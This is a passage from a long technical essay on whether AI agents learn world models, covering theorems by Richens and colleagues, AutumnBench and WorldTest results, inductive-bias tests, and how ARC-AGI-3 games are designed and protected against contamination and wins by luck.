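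The thought experiment gives more support to the claim that new evidence is needed than to the claim that each learner must act. Students today can learn quantum mechanics from a book because other people did the experiments. Astronomers learned a great deal about planets they could not manipulate, though they did choose where to look. Silver and Sutton's argument is mainly about the limits of human data, and a system could have a good world model well within those limits.

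The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024, holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent can only ever have an approximate model and has to keep updating it. More computing power will not close the gap, partly because sensors will improve too and reveal more detail. Javed and Sutton also consider the world far more complex than any simulator and call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with them.

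*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. If the platonic hypothesis is right, training in a rich enough range of simulations could produce agents that cope with the real world straight away. An agent will always have to decide what to remember and forget if the big world hypothesis is right.

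A small game can't settle this, because all its rules fit easily in an agent's notes. The hypothesis is also an argument for continual learning, which doesn't have to involve acting. A person who follows the news every day keeps updating a model of politics without taking part in it. A big world implies a need for action only if we also assume that the agent must choose which part of the world to learn about, or that it most needs to predict the effects of its own actions.

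Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a prominent advocate of learning world models from observation. In 2022 he proposed an architecture that combines such models with planning. He now gives action a large role in learning. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) calls learning from observation System A and learning from action System B, and proposes combining them in machines.

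Their main evidence for System A comes from infants. Six-month-olds can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. This happens even though they have little control over what they see. Infants are also surprised by physically impossible events. Walking belongs to System B, since children learn it by trial and error rather than by first imitating how other people move. System A works well with large amounts of data, but it has no way to select what to observe next and has difficulty distinguishing correlation from causation. System B can find new solutions but often needs a huge number of attempts.

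Dupoux and colleagues think that System A, which learns by watching, and System B, which learns by acting, can make up for each other's weaknesses. A predictive model from System A can spare System B much blind trial and error, provided the model takes the agent's own actions as input. System B can collect informative data and carry out interventions that reveal causes. A third component, System M, would control when the agent watches and when it acts. They describe the design as a blueprint that needs substantial further work, and it has not yet been shown to succeed.

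Dupoux and colleagues partly agree with Silver and Sutton about the need for interaction, and cite them for the view that AI cannot learn beyond current human knowledge without it. The two groups differ more over what counts as learning. Dupoux and colleagues write that today's AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, because their networks no longer change. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within the model's working context. By their broader definition, a model with a fixed network has learned something if it works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game and stores them in its notes. The 2026 results on that benchmark are hard to describe as anything other than learning.

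### Using a world model without acting

A world model can be useful to an agent that makes predictions but never acts, such as a weather forecaster. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world from evidence without acting in the world. Its world model would assign probabilities to different explanations and update them as evidence came in. Part of the appeal is safety, because an agent with its own goals can do harm that a system limited to answering questions cannot do directly.

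Even planning can take place entirely inside the model. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, the planner compares the predicted results of several possible actions and picks one. The paper measures the choice by its regret, the expected value of the best action minus that of the chosen one. If braking is worth 0.9 and swerving 0.6, a planner that chooses to swerve has a regret of 0.3. A passenger could make the same comparison and tell the driver what to do.

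A plan still has no effect until someone or something carries it out. Using a model is also harder to separate from learning it in an unfamiliar game, because a failed plan often reveals what is wrong with the model. A system that predicted every transition of an ARC-AGI-3 game correctly but sent no inputs would score zero despite knowing how the game works, because the benchmark tests knowledge and action together.

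### Finding a world model in an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's behaviour can sometimes show that it has a world model. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed rules that may involve chance. The agent sees the whole state, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. A world model here is a good enough estimate, for every action and every two states, of the probability $p$ that the action leads from the first state to the second.

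The agent receives goals in the form of instructions, such as "reach this state, then take that action, then reach one of these states". The number of steps in the instruction is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, in which case fulfilling any of them is enough. The theorem covers agents whose chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, for all goals up to a depth of $n$. From the choices of such an agent, one can compute an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each probability, with an error that satisfies

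$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is perfect ($\delta = 0$) at goals of up to 51 steps, the bound is 0.1. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.9$) has the same bound if it does so for goals of up to 501 steps. The bound is larger relative to the true probability when events are rare. With a true probability of 0.01, the perfect agent at 51 steps has a bound of 0.02, twice the probability, so it need not have learned much about that event.

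In the proof, the agent makes a kind of bet. For example, a faulty key might move a figure left with a probability of 0.7. The agent has to press it ten times, returning to the same starting state before each press. It can commit either to the goal that the key works at most $r$ times or to the goal that it works more than $r$ times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen.

At $r = 6$, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a perfect agent picks "more". At $r = 7$, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it picks "at most". The switch happens at the median number of successes, so the questioner can infer that the key works about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

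Only goals with several steps force an agent to have a model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals for the very next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The theorem applies however the agent acquired its ability. Richens and colleagues trained agents on recordings of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five actions, so the agents had not chosen any of the actions they learned from. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still extract a model with a low average error from the agents' choices. Agents trained on longer recordings could handle deeper goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. The theorem establishes that a generally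 competent agent has the information in a world model, but it does not rule out that the agent learned it all by watching.

The recovered model may also leave out causes. If the lamp and bell change at the same moment and the agent's actions affect them only through a main switch, the agent can predict every result without knowing which of the two controls the other. It would need that knowledge to predict what would happen if someone cut the wire between them. According to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), agents that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

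*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half, and part of the state may be hidden. An agent that chooses partly at random must still contain a world model, but the model recovered from it is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals, each with only two alternatives, is enough.

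Researchers can look for a world model by questioning an agent about its choices, as Richens and colleagues do, or by examining a network's internal activity, for instance by training a second program to read the positions of game pieces from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the second approach may reveal knowledge that theirs misses, because an agent with a good model can still be a bad planner. So an agent doesn't have to act to show that it has a world model, though competent choices across many goals are unusually strong evidence.

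A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence of a world model than the theorem might suggest. The theorem's error bound would be zero in a deterministic game, where every transition has a probability of 0 or 1, but these games can hide part of the state, and a player who destroys an object may be unable to recover it without restarting. More importantly, the theorem requires an agent that can pursue many different goals in the same environment, while each level of a game has one winning condition. The program that replays recorded human moves meets that condition on every public level but has no way to pursue a different goal.

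## Testing what an agent has learned, apart from whether it wins

One way to detect an agent that has only memorised winning moves is to let it explore a game and then give it a problem it could not have rehearsed. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built AutumnBench around this idea in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*.

Players can also win by chance. In some AutumnBench problems, the player must bring part of a grid into a given arrangement. Warrier and colleagues had a program choose actions at random for up to 1,000 steps, and on average it reached the goal 39.9% of the time. In nine of the 43 environments it always reached the goal, so a win there is no evidence that the player knows any of the rules.

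A common alternative is to test how well a model predicts the next frame. In the AutumnBench environment 6JVMF, a single blue cell wanders over a black 16×16 grid. A model that always predicts no change gets at least 254 of the 256 cells right at each step, or over 99%, while missing the blue cell's every move. Stricter scoring would fix that, but the test would still cover only the situations in the recording, so a false belief about BP35's green supports, for example, could go unnoticed.

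In the 2026 version of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier and colleagues propose asking environment-level queries, whose answers depend on the rules of the whole environment and not on one recorded run. Examples are whether a player can reach a certain arrangement at all, and what an intervention would do. A model that correctly predicted every possible transition could in principle answer these queries by simulation, but no recording covers every transition.

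### WorldTest

WorldTest is the general procedure, and AutumnBench is one set of environments and problems that follows it. It starts from a base environment $\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, O, T, \Omega \rangle$. The first three symbols stand for the possible states, actions and observations. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $\Omega$ determines what the agent sees. There is no reward. A transformation then turns this environment into a test:

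$$\tau(\mathcal{M}, \xi) = (\mathcal{M}', R, H).$$

The transformation $\tau$ is a type of question, and $\xi$ supplies the details of one question of that type. Together they produce a challenge environment $\mathcal{M}'$, a rule $R$ for scoring what the agent does there, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps it gets. Warrier and colleagues compare this to a cook who knows their own kitchen and then has to work in a rented one. If $\tau$ is "find out what is different", $\xi$ might be "the knives are in another drawer". $\mathcal{M}'$ is the rented kitchen, $R$ awards points for noticing the knives, and $H$ is the time the cook has to look around.

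A test has six steps:

1. The examiner tells the agent what type of problem to expect, which actions it will have and how the scoring works, but not the particular question.
2. The agent explores the base environment without any reward. It can reset the environment as often as it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The examiner draws $\xi$ at random and builds the challenge.
4. The agent uses what it has learned to form a policy for the challenge.
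5. The agent acts in the challenge environment for $H$ steps.
6. The rule $R$ converts the resulting observations and actions into a score.

WorldTest lets the agent explore without penalty, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts every action against the player. WorldTest therefore doesn't measure how efficiently an agent learns, which is the core of Chollet's definition of intelligence. Its exploration phase is also not quite free of goals, because the agent learns in the first step what to prepare for. A player who expects to look for a changed rule has a reason to study normal behaviour.

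WorldTest scores an agent only on what it does, so it can compare a person with any kind of AI system. Some other tests require a world model to take the form of a program, a causal graph or a predicted image, which rules out comparisons with people. However, a low WorldTest score could mean either that the agent failed to learn the rules or that it failed to use them.

### Three problems in each environment

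AutumnBench has 129 problems, three for each of its 43 environments. The grids range from 3×3 to 25×25 cells, and most are 16×16. Some environments imitate physical processes such as plant growth, and others resemble Atari games or the strategy game Nim. About two fifths involve chance. Their designers wrote the environments in Autumn, a small programming language. Much of an Autumn program consists of clauses that pair a condition with a change to the state, like the mechanisms of BP35. The environments have between one and 36 such clauses.

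Warrier and colleagues introduce the language with a treasure hunt on a 5×5 grid. The player moves a grey probe with the arrow keys. A blue bar in the top row shows how far the probe is from the nearest treasure, with a random error of up to one unit. One treasure is visible as a gold cell, and clicking a hidden treasure turns it gold.

In a **planning** problem, the player sees target colours for some of the cells and has to produce them. Success scores 1 and failure 0, and the player can no longer reset. In the treasure hunt, the target might be a grey cell in the bottom-left corner with a gold cell to its right, where a treasure is hidden. The probe starts in the left column, just below the bar, so a player who knows the rules presses down three times and clicks the cell to the right. A player who thinks the probe uncovers treasures by touching them would move it over that cell and see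 nothing happen.

In a **change detection** problem, the environment starts out normal and one of its rules changes later. The player has to find the first frame that could not have occurred under the old rules. If $o'$ stands for the observations and $a$ for the actions, that frame is at the step $t^*$ for which

$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(o'_{0:t^*} \mid a_{1:t^*}) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\mathcal{M}}(o'_{0:t^*-1} \mid a_{1:t^*-1}) > 0.$$

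Suppose the probe arrives next to the visible gold cell at step 12, and from then on the bar measures the distance to the farthest treasure instead of the nearest. With a treasure one cell away, the old rules allow at most three lit cells in the bar. If all five light up, random error can't explain it, and $t^*$ is 12. A player who hadn't learned how large the error can be might dismiss the reading as noise.

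An answer of 11 or 12 scores 1 here, and anything earlier scores 0. For a later answer $t$, the score is

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - x e^{-x}} - 1.178, \qquad x = t/t^*.$$

Answering frame 24 scores 0.71 and answering frame 36 scores 0.44. The score never falls below 0.199, however late the answer, so an agent benefits from guessing late. The program that acted at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average. If it then always picked the last frame, it would average at least 0.16 without knowing anything about the environment.

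In **masked-frame prediction**, the player steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the grid towards the end. The player then picks one of six options for the masked part of the final frame. Only one option is possible, even in environments that involve chance.

Warrier and colleagues published the notes that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet kept during the masked-frame problem in 6JVMF. While exploring, Claude pressed the arrow keys, saw the blue cell move, and concluded that the left key moves the cell right and the other three keys move it left. It also clicked a few cells and noted that clicks do nothing. It recorded no attempt to use the "do nothing" action. The recording in the test opened with a series of turns without any action, and the cell still moved in several directions. The cell had probably been moving at random from the start, and Claude could have suspected this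 after a single idle turn during exploration.

A mask then covered an 8×8 area, the recording showed three clicks inside it, and blue cells began to emerge at its edges. Claude's notes place three blue cells outside the mask in the last frame. If each click adds a wandering cell, as the recording suggests, there were four in total and one was still behind the mask. Claude chose an option because its blue cells seemed to match the places clicked, although the cells had had at least nine turns to move away, and it scored 0. Claude solved the planning problem in 6JVMF, but that is one of the nine planning problems that random play always solves.

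### People and models on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem, about five per person. Their main comparison was with three reasoning models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They added two more, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3, to study the effect of cost. For the 2026 version they also ran Claude Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. People scored 90.2% overall. The models' scores, in per cent, were much lower:

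| | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3 | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Random play and guessing | 16 or more | 16.7 | 39.9 | 24 or more |

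The last row combines the random program's results with the guessing strategies described above. All the 2025 models did worse at planning than random play, but the comparison is uneven because the random program had 1,000 steps and the models took far fewer. Claude 4 Sonnet's history averaged about 13,000 tokens (pieces of text) by the end of a test. The models may have failed some tests because they gave up too early. Even so, the 2025 planning scores and most of the change detection scores are poor evidence that the models had learned the rules.

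The models did better in environments that involve chance than in deterministic ones, while people did equally well in both. This may be because the environments with chance tend to have simpler programs, with about three conditional clauses compared with six in the deterministic ones.

More expensive models scored better in 25 of the 43 environments. In the other 18, scores stayed flat or fell as the cost per problem rose. Warrier and colleagues take this as a sign of limits that more computing power alone can't overcome. They also note that most of these 18 environments are very easy or very hard, which makes a trend difficult to detect with only a handful of models. Opus 4.6 later beat the best of the 2025 models by 12 percentage points and was the first to score above zero in two of the environments. In 12 environments, every model still scored zero on all three problems.

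Opus 4.6 predates the 2026 rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so its AutumnBench result is a poor guide to what the latest models could do. Some evidence suggests that learning from unscored practice remained difficult for slightly newer models. The research group Epoch AI had models play part of the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times and scored only the final playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. These models had the rulebook and knew the goal, so their difficulty was not in discovering the rules.

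### How they explored

Because an Autumn program lists its conditional rules, researchers can check which rules took effect while a player was exploring. People triggered 92.5% of the rules on average, while the models ranged from 69.3% for Qwen3 to 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Four of the five models tended to score higher in environments where they had triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.40. A model can hardly predict a rule it has never seen take effect, but the moderate correlations suggest that seeing a rule take effect is not enough to predict it.

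People also reset the environment more often and more systematically. To isolate the effect of one action, an experimenter can reset, repeat the same moves and change just one of them. Warrier and colleagues measured this by comparing the actions just before and just after each reset. For example, "left, left, click" before a reset and "left, left, wait" after it share two of three actions in the same order, for a ratio of 0.67. The average ratio was 0.64 for people, 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.19 for o3. This is good evidence that people used resets for controlled experiments, though some may have been repeating moves out of habit.

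The data on doing nothing are harder to interpret. Resets and "do nothing" actions each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, while the two together made up only about 2% of Claude 4 Sonnet's and 11.5% of o3's. But people saw the grid update three to eight times a second, and the interface recorded "do nothing" whenever they didn't act in time, so a person who stopped to think would also see how the environment changes on its own. The models had unlimited time for each move and had to choose "do nothing" to see this.

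People's actions also became more predictable as they explored, more so than the models' did. Warrier and colleagues interpret this as a sign of learning, since someone who knows what they want to find out stops pressing keys at random. But a player who kept pressing the same key would look just as focused by this measure, so it means little without the scores.

Their other diagnosis is that the models often fail to revise their beliefs. Especially in masked-frame problems, a model would notice that the recording contradicted a rule it had learned, then answer according to the old rule anyway. The evidence comes from the models' notes, and it is unclear how many of the failures this diagnosis explains.

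An agent must also be able to use the rules it has learned. Warrier and colleagues tested an agent that had complete access to the environments' true transitions, and it still scored well below people on all three types of problem because it lacked a good enough way of using this perfect simulator. An AutumnBench score therefore measures both an agent's world model and its ability to reason from that model.

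### Problems with the comparison

The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem, not the average. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because the quality of online participants' work varied a lot and they wanted to represent a person who takes the task seriously. On a pass-or-fail problem, the usual way of calculating a percentile gives a full score if at least five of the 20 people succeed. The human score on a set of problems could therefore be 100% even if three quarters of the people failed each one.

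Each model, by contrast, had one run per problem. A model with a 30% chance of solving each pass-or-fail problem would score about 30% in single runs, but about 79% with 20 runs per problem and the 80th-percentile rule. The real increase would probably be smaller, since models tend to solve some problems reliably and others never. Still, the two procedures are too different for the size of the gap to mean much. Averaging over all participants, or using the same percentile for both groups, would be fairer.

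Single runs also make it hard to rank the models. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 13 of the 43 masked-frame problems, o3 solved 12, and the two Gemini models solved 11 each. Random guessing would solve at least 11 about one time in eleven.

The wording of the instructions may also affect scores. Warrier and colleagues tried four prompts on 24 of the problems. The scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by less than seven percentage points, but Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 26% with the original prompt to 6% with one that Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool produced. The researchers conclude that capability matters more than prompting. With so few problems, part of Claude's drop could be chance, but 20 points is large compared with the differences between the models.

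One result suggests that AutumnBench measures a real ability despite these limitations. The six models' rankings had a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match) with their rankings on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The correlation with a mathematics competition was only 0.26. Six models are too few to establish much, and newer models tend to be better at many things, which could also explain the match with SWE-bench Verified.

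### Testing what a model finds easy to learn

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for a world model by teaching a trained network something new. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the rest by assumption, and its inductive bias is the kind of assumption it tends to make. A network that has learned the states of an environment should tend to treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state.

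One of their environments is a row of five positions. A marker starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers assign each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on a small set of labelled sequences, and see how it labels others. They repeat this with many random labellings. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat{m}(x)$ is the label the network predicts, they measure two things:

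$$P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat{m}(x) \neq \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

One measure is high if the network gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and the other is high if it distinguishes between different states. Both are necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

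Vafa and colleagues also applied the method to the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on the moves of 20 million games, and about 90% or more of the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had not given the network a tendency to rely on the state of the board.

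The networks seem to have tracked only as much of the board as they needed to find the legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks also had more trouble telling two boards apart when both had the same legal moves.

In their best-known example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them, but the formula for one sample of solar systems was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which contains neither the distance nor the second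 mass. Four other samples gave four other formulas. A comparison model with direct access to the true state recovered Newton's law every time. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that next-frame prediction is too narrow a test. But it comes from small networks that learned one kind of sequence and never took actions, so it doesn't show that a frontier model in an unfamiliar game has the same weakness.

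Many researchers instead use a second program, called a probe, to read the state from the network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues object that a probe may find information that the network never uses. The result can also depend on how the researcher describes the state. In earlier work on Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether the description inverted the board according to whose turn it was. The inductive-bias test avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two states are the same. But it could miss information that a probe might find, because a network might hold the full state in a form that a short round of further training fails to exploit.

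The inductive-bias test depends less on planning skill than WorldTest does, because the network only has to produce labels. It can also reveal which distinctions the network hasn't learned. For example, a network that had learned the ARC-AGI-3 game LS20 but ignored the number of lives would treat positions with one life and three lives as the same, and the second measure would detect this. But the researchers need to know the true states in advance and retrain the model on many small sets of examples. They can't retrain a person the way Vafa and colleagues retrained their networks. The test also doesn't measure exploration, since the researchers choose all the data.

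## How environments are made unfamiliar

A test of learning only works if the player doesn't already know the environment. A model whose training data included the rules of BP35 could finish the game without working anything out, and its answers to environment-level queries would look the same as those of a model that had just learned the rules.

Whether a game is new depends on who is playing it. Designers can make a game unlike the others in their benchmark and unlike the games people already play, but they can't check it against a frontier model's training data, because AI companies don't disclose that data. The data also changes with each new model, so a game that was in no model's training data in March may be in the data for a model released in September.

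### How a secret task can be familiar

Benchmark contamination occurs when test material, or something very like it, gets into a model's training data. Chollet and colleagues found signs of it when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of static grid tasks from 2025. Models receive these tasks as arrays of digits rather than as the coloured grids people see. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colours, but Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. Matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right about one time in 90.

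Gemini apparently recognised the ARC format from the digits alone. It could have picked up the colours from the hundreds of ARC tasks that have been public for years, so this doesn't show that it had seen the answers. Chollet and colleagues think exposure to the public tasks helped models solve the hidden ones, but they can't tell how much it helped or whether the exposure was deliberate.

Keeping the test tasks secret gives little protection if a developer can generate enough similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A model writes new tasks in the style of the benchmark and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating the process can produce millions of tasks. If every task in a benchmark combined three operations, each from a list of 30, there would be 27,000 combinations,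 and a million random tasks would include each one about 37 times. The model would then have practised the combination in a hidden test task many times without seeing the task itself.

In Chollet's formula, such training increases the priors and reduces the generalisation difficulty, so the same score indicates less intelligence. The practice is common, and teams often do it openly. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on generated tasks to train a small model. It scored only 24%, so generated data do not guarantee a high score. The same method could work for interactive environments, because a program can check whether a player has won a game.

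### How ARC Prize designs its games

Human designers made every ARC-AGI-3 game by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The designer writes a description for the team to review, then builds a prototype and tests it on colleagues and finally on outside players. Coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on members of the public, and the finished benchmark has 135.

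The Foundation wants the difficulty to come from a game's logic, so it keeps everything else simple. All the games share the grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours and the small set of keys and clicks. They assume only core knowledge priors, the basic notions that people acquire very early in life, typically before the age of four. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four kinds, all of which matter in games described earlier:

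| Core knowledge | What a player should already understand | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things hold together, persist, move and collide | Seeing the figure in BP35 as one thing |
| Geometry and topology | Symmetry, rotation, inside and outside | Turning the container in CD82 |
| Simple physics | Gravity, momentum, bouncing | Understanding the upward pull in BP35 |
| Agents | Some things pursue aims | Predicting the enemy in TU93 |

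The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures of things like keys and flowers. They also avoid cultural conventions, such as green for "go". These rules keep a model from using its knowledge of language and culture, but players can still read conventions into a game. For example, the person who guessed that the green endpoint in TU93 was the goal may have relied on its colour, its position or both.

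Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that is easy for people and AI, and it replaces instructions by letting players find out what their actions do. Later levels get harder mainly by combining what the player has already learned. The Foundation considers it bad design to take a single mechanism and only make the levels bigger, so every game has several mechanisms, such as rotating and pouring in CD82.

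### Whether two games are really different

If many games in a benchmark had the same solution, a high score would show less than it seems to. The Foundation checks for this by comparing the programs that solve its games. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the lengths of separate programs for games A and B, and $L_{AB}$ the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

$$L_{AB} \le \frac{L_A + L_B}{2}.$$

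Suppose both games are mazes, and each separate program is a 300-line list of moves. A general maze solver of 200 lines could replace both lists, so the games fail the test. If game B is instead about mixing paint, the two programs might share only the 100 lines that read the grid. The joint program would then have 500 lines, more than the limit of 300, so the games would pass.

This test is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. If the separate programs are as short as possible, a pair can fail only when a single program of that same length solves both games. Two games whose shortest programs are 100 lines each, with 90 lines in common, would need a joint program of about 110 lines and would pass. The two mazes fail only because a list of moves is a longer program than solving a maze requires.

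The comparison also covers only the Foundation's own games. Its designers must avoid resemblances to commercial games too, but for this they rely on their own knowledge and judgement.

### Ruling out wins by luck

Because random play could win some of the games in the 2025 preview, the Foundation now has software play each game at random for up to 50,000 steps, to check that nobody is likely to complete a level by accident. In a longer run of 1,000,000 steps, random play must not complete any level except the tutorial. The Foundation also does a run of the same length across all the levels to check for crashes, invalid frames and errors in the hidden state. It built its game engine to produce at least 1,000 frames per second, so a million steps take no more than about 17 minutes.

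A random run may miss a rare lucky win, so the software also estimates the probability of one from its graph of each level's states. It builds the graph by trying every valid action from the opening position onwards and merging routes that lead to the same state, until it has covered the whole level or reaches a limit on time or size. If $p(s)$ is the chance that random play wins from state $s$, then

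$$p(s) = \frac{1}{|A_s|}\sum_{a \in A_s} p\big(F(s,a)\big),$$

where $A_s$ is the set of valid actions in that state and $F$ gives the next state. The value is 1 once the player has won and 0 once they have lost. Starting from these end points, a program can work out the chance of winning from the opening position.

Many levels have too many states to map completely, but a partial map can still give limits on the chance of winning. Counting every unexplored branch as a loss gives the lower limit, and counting every one as a win gives the upper limit.

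The Foundation accepts a level if random play wins no more than once in 10,000 attempts. In a hypothetical level with four keys, where any mistake is fatal, random play would find a six-press solution once in 4,096 attempts, which is too often, and a seven-press solution once in 16,384, which is rare enough. Random play wins the first level of LS20 once in 355 attempts, 28 times as often as the threshold allows. The Foundation tolerates this because the level is a tutorial. LS20 also dates from the preview, before the competition had shown how far random search could get.

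These checks don't rule out smarter kinds of random search. For example, a level might show four buttons of 16 cells each and require the player to click three of them in the right order, with only three clicks allowed. A player who clicks random cells hits the right button once in 256 tries, so they win about once in 17 million attempts. A player who has learned only which cells respond to clicks, and picks among the buttons at random, wins once in 64. StochasticGoose, the winner of the preview competition, did something similar. ARC Prize reports that it wasted nearly 350 clicks on the preview game VC33 before it learned what was clickable. The benchmark protects against such agents mainly through its scoring, which penalises wasted actions.

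### Public and private games

The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and withholds the other 110 in two sets of 55. Frontier models play the semi-private set through their providers' interfaces, which creates a small risk of a leak because the providers' servers receive the frames. The fully private set is for the annual competition, and the Foundation shares it with very few partners. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one, a reversal from ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public tasks for each private one.

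The private games are also harder, combine mechanisms in deeper ways and use a wider range of mechanisms, most of which don't appear in the public games. This is meant to counter training on generated lookalikes, since even millions of variations on the public games will cover only part of what the private ones require.

An early experiment suggests the games differ enough for this to matter. The Foundation had researchers build harnesses with access to only the three public preview games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. The strategies developed on those few games were excellent for some of the others and useless for the rest. For example, a harness from a team at Duke University helped Claude Opus 4.6 a great deal on a variant of TR87 but not at all on BP35.

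The public games are now a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar environments. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on them, but warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games and may have been trained on them. The experimenters withheld the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognise a game by its appearance or behaviour, as Gemini apparently recognised ARC-AGI-2 from the digits in its tasks.

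*Schema* (2026) reports that models whose training data end before the games' release score at most 30% on the public games in the official basic harness. The dates rule out exposure to most of these games, but not to LS20, FT09 and VC33, which had been online since the preview in July 2025. *Schema* also presents its own harness, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finish all 25 games, and interprets the results as showing that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments. That may be right, but results on private games are better evidence for it. The Foundation never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

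On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 with the more favourable of ARC Prize's two harnesses. A leak large enough to explain this seems unlikely, and the results of the 2026 competition are further evidence against one. The competing agents run on limited hardware with no internet access, so no company can collect the test games from them. According to Faisal, the winner scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which uses an open-source language model and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It tests its ideas about each game in short bursts of actions and keeps files of the ideas it has confirmed and rejected. Its network does not train on the test games.

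The agent must have learned the rules of these particular games while playing, but it may have practiced a lot on similar ones. The developers of an open-source model can also generate similar games, and one of Frieder's selected submissions used weights that had been trained further with reinforcement learning. The Foundation calls preparation for this type of game domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it by testing only general-purpose models on its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect how a company trained such a model. Private games with different mechanisms make this preparation harder, but a developer can generate games with a much wider range of mechanisms than the public set contains.

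### New games from old ones

A fixed set of games becomes less useful as players get to know it. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins, Chollet and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend that a benchmark keep producing new games. They define a novel game as one whose rules, object properties or goals are hidden at first or change during play, so that the player has to build a new world model or revise an old one. A game does not count as novel if only its layout or colour scheme is new.

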